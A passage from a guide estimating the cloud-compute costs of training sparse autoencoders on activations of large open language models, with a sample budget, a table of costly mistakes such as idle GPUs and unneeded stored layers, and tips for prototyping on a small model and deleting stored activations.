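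With $5,000 and V3, for example, a group could spend about $300 on a day of setup and probes, and $600 on dictionaries at four layers. If failed runs and evaluation tripled the total, the project would cost about $2,700. The same plan with Llama would cost about $5,400, so the group would have to drop a layer or two.

### Mistakes that waste the most money

Most of the expensive mistakes involve machines that sit idle or data that nobody uses.

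| Mistake | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Saving all 61 layers of V3 for a billion tokens when one would do, and keeping them for a month | $19,800 |
| Writing and debugging code on eight H200s for four weeks of eight-hour days | $5,900 |
| Repeating a billion-token Llama run because the activations were misaligned | $2,590 |
| Leaving eight H200s running from Friday evening to Monday morning | $2,300 |

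Researchers can write most of the code on an 8-billion-parameter model, which fits on a single GPU. NNsight code then needs few changes to run on Llama 405B besides the model's name and the layer numbers. Before the full run, they should check the large model's last-layer activations against its output scores. This takes minutes and can catch a misaligned dataset, which may otherwise go unnoticed until someone has trained an SAE on it.

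An automatic shutdown after 30 idle minutes would limit the cost of a forgotten machine to about $18. Stored activations need a deletion date too, because keeping 33 TB of Llama activations costs about $750 a month, even after the paper is finished.
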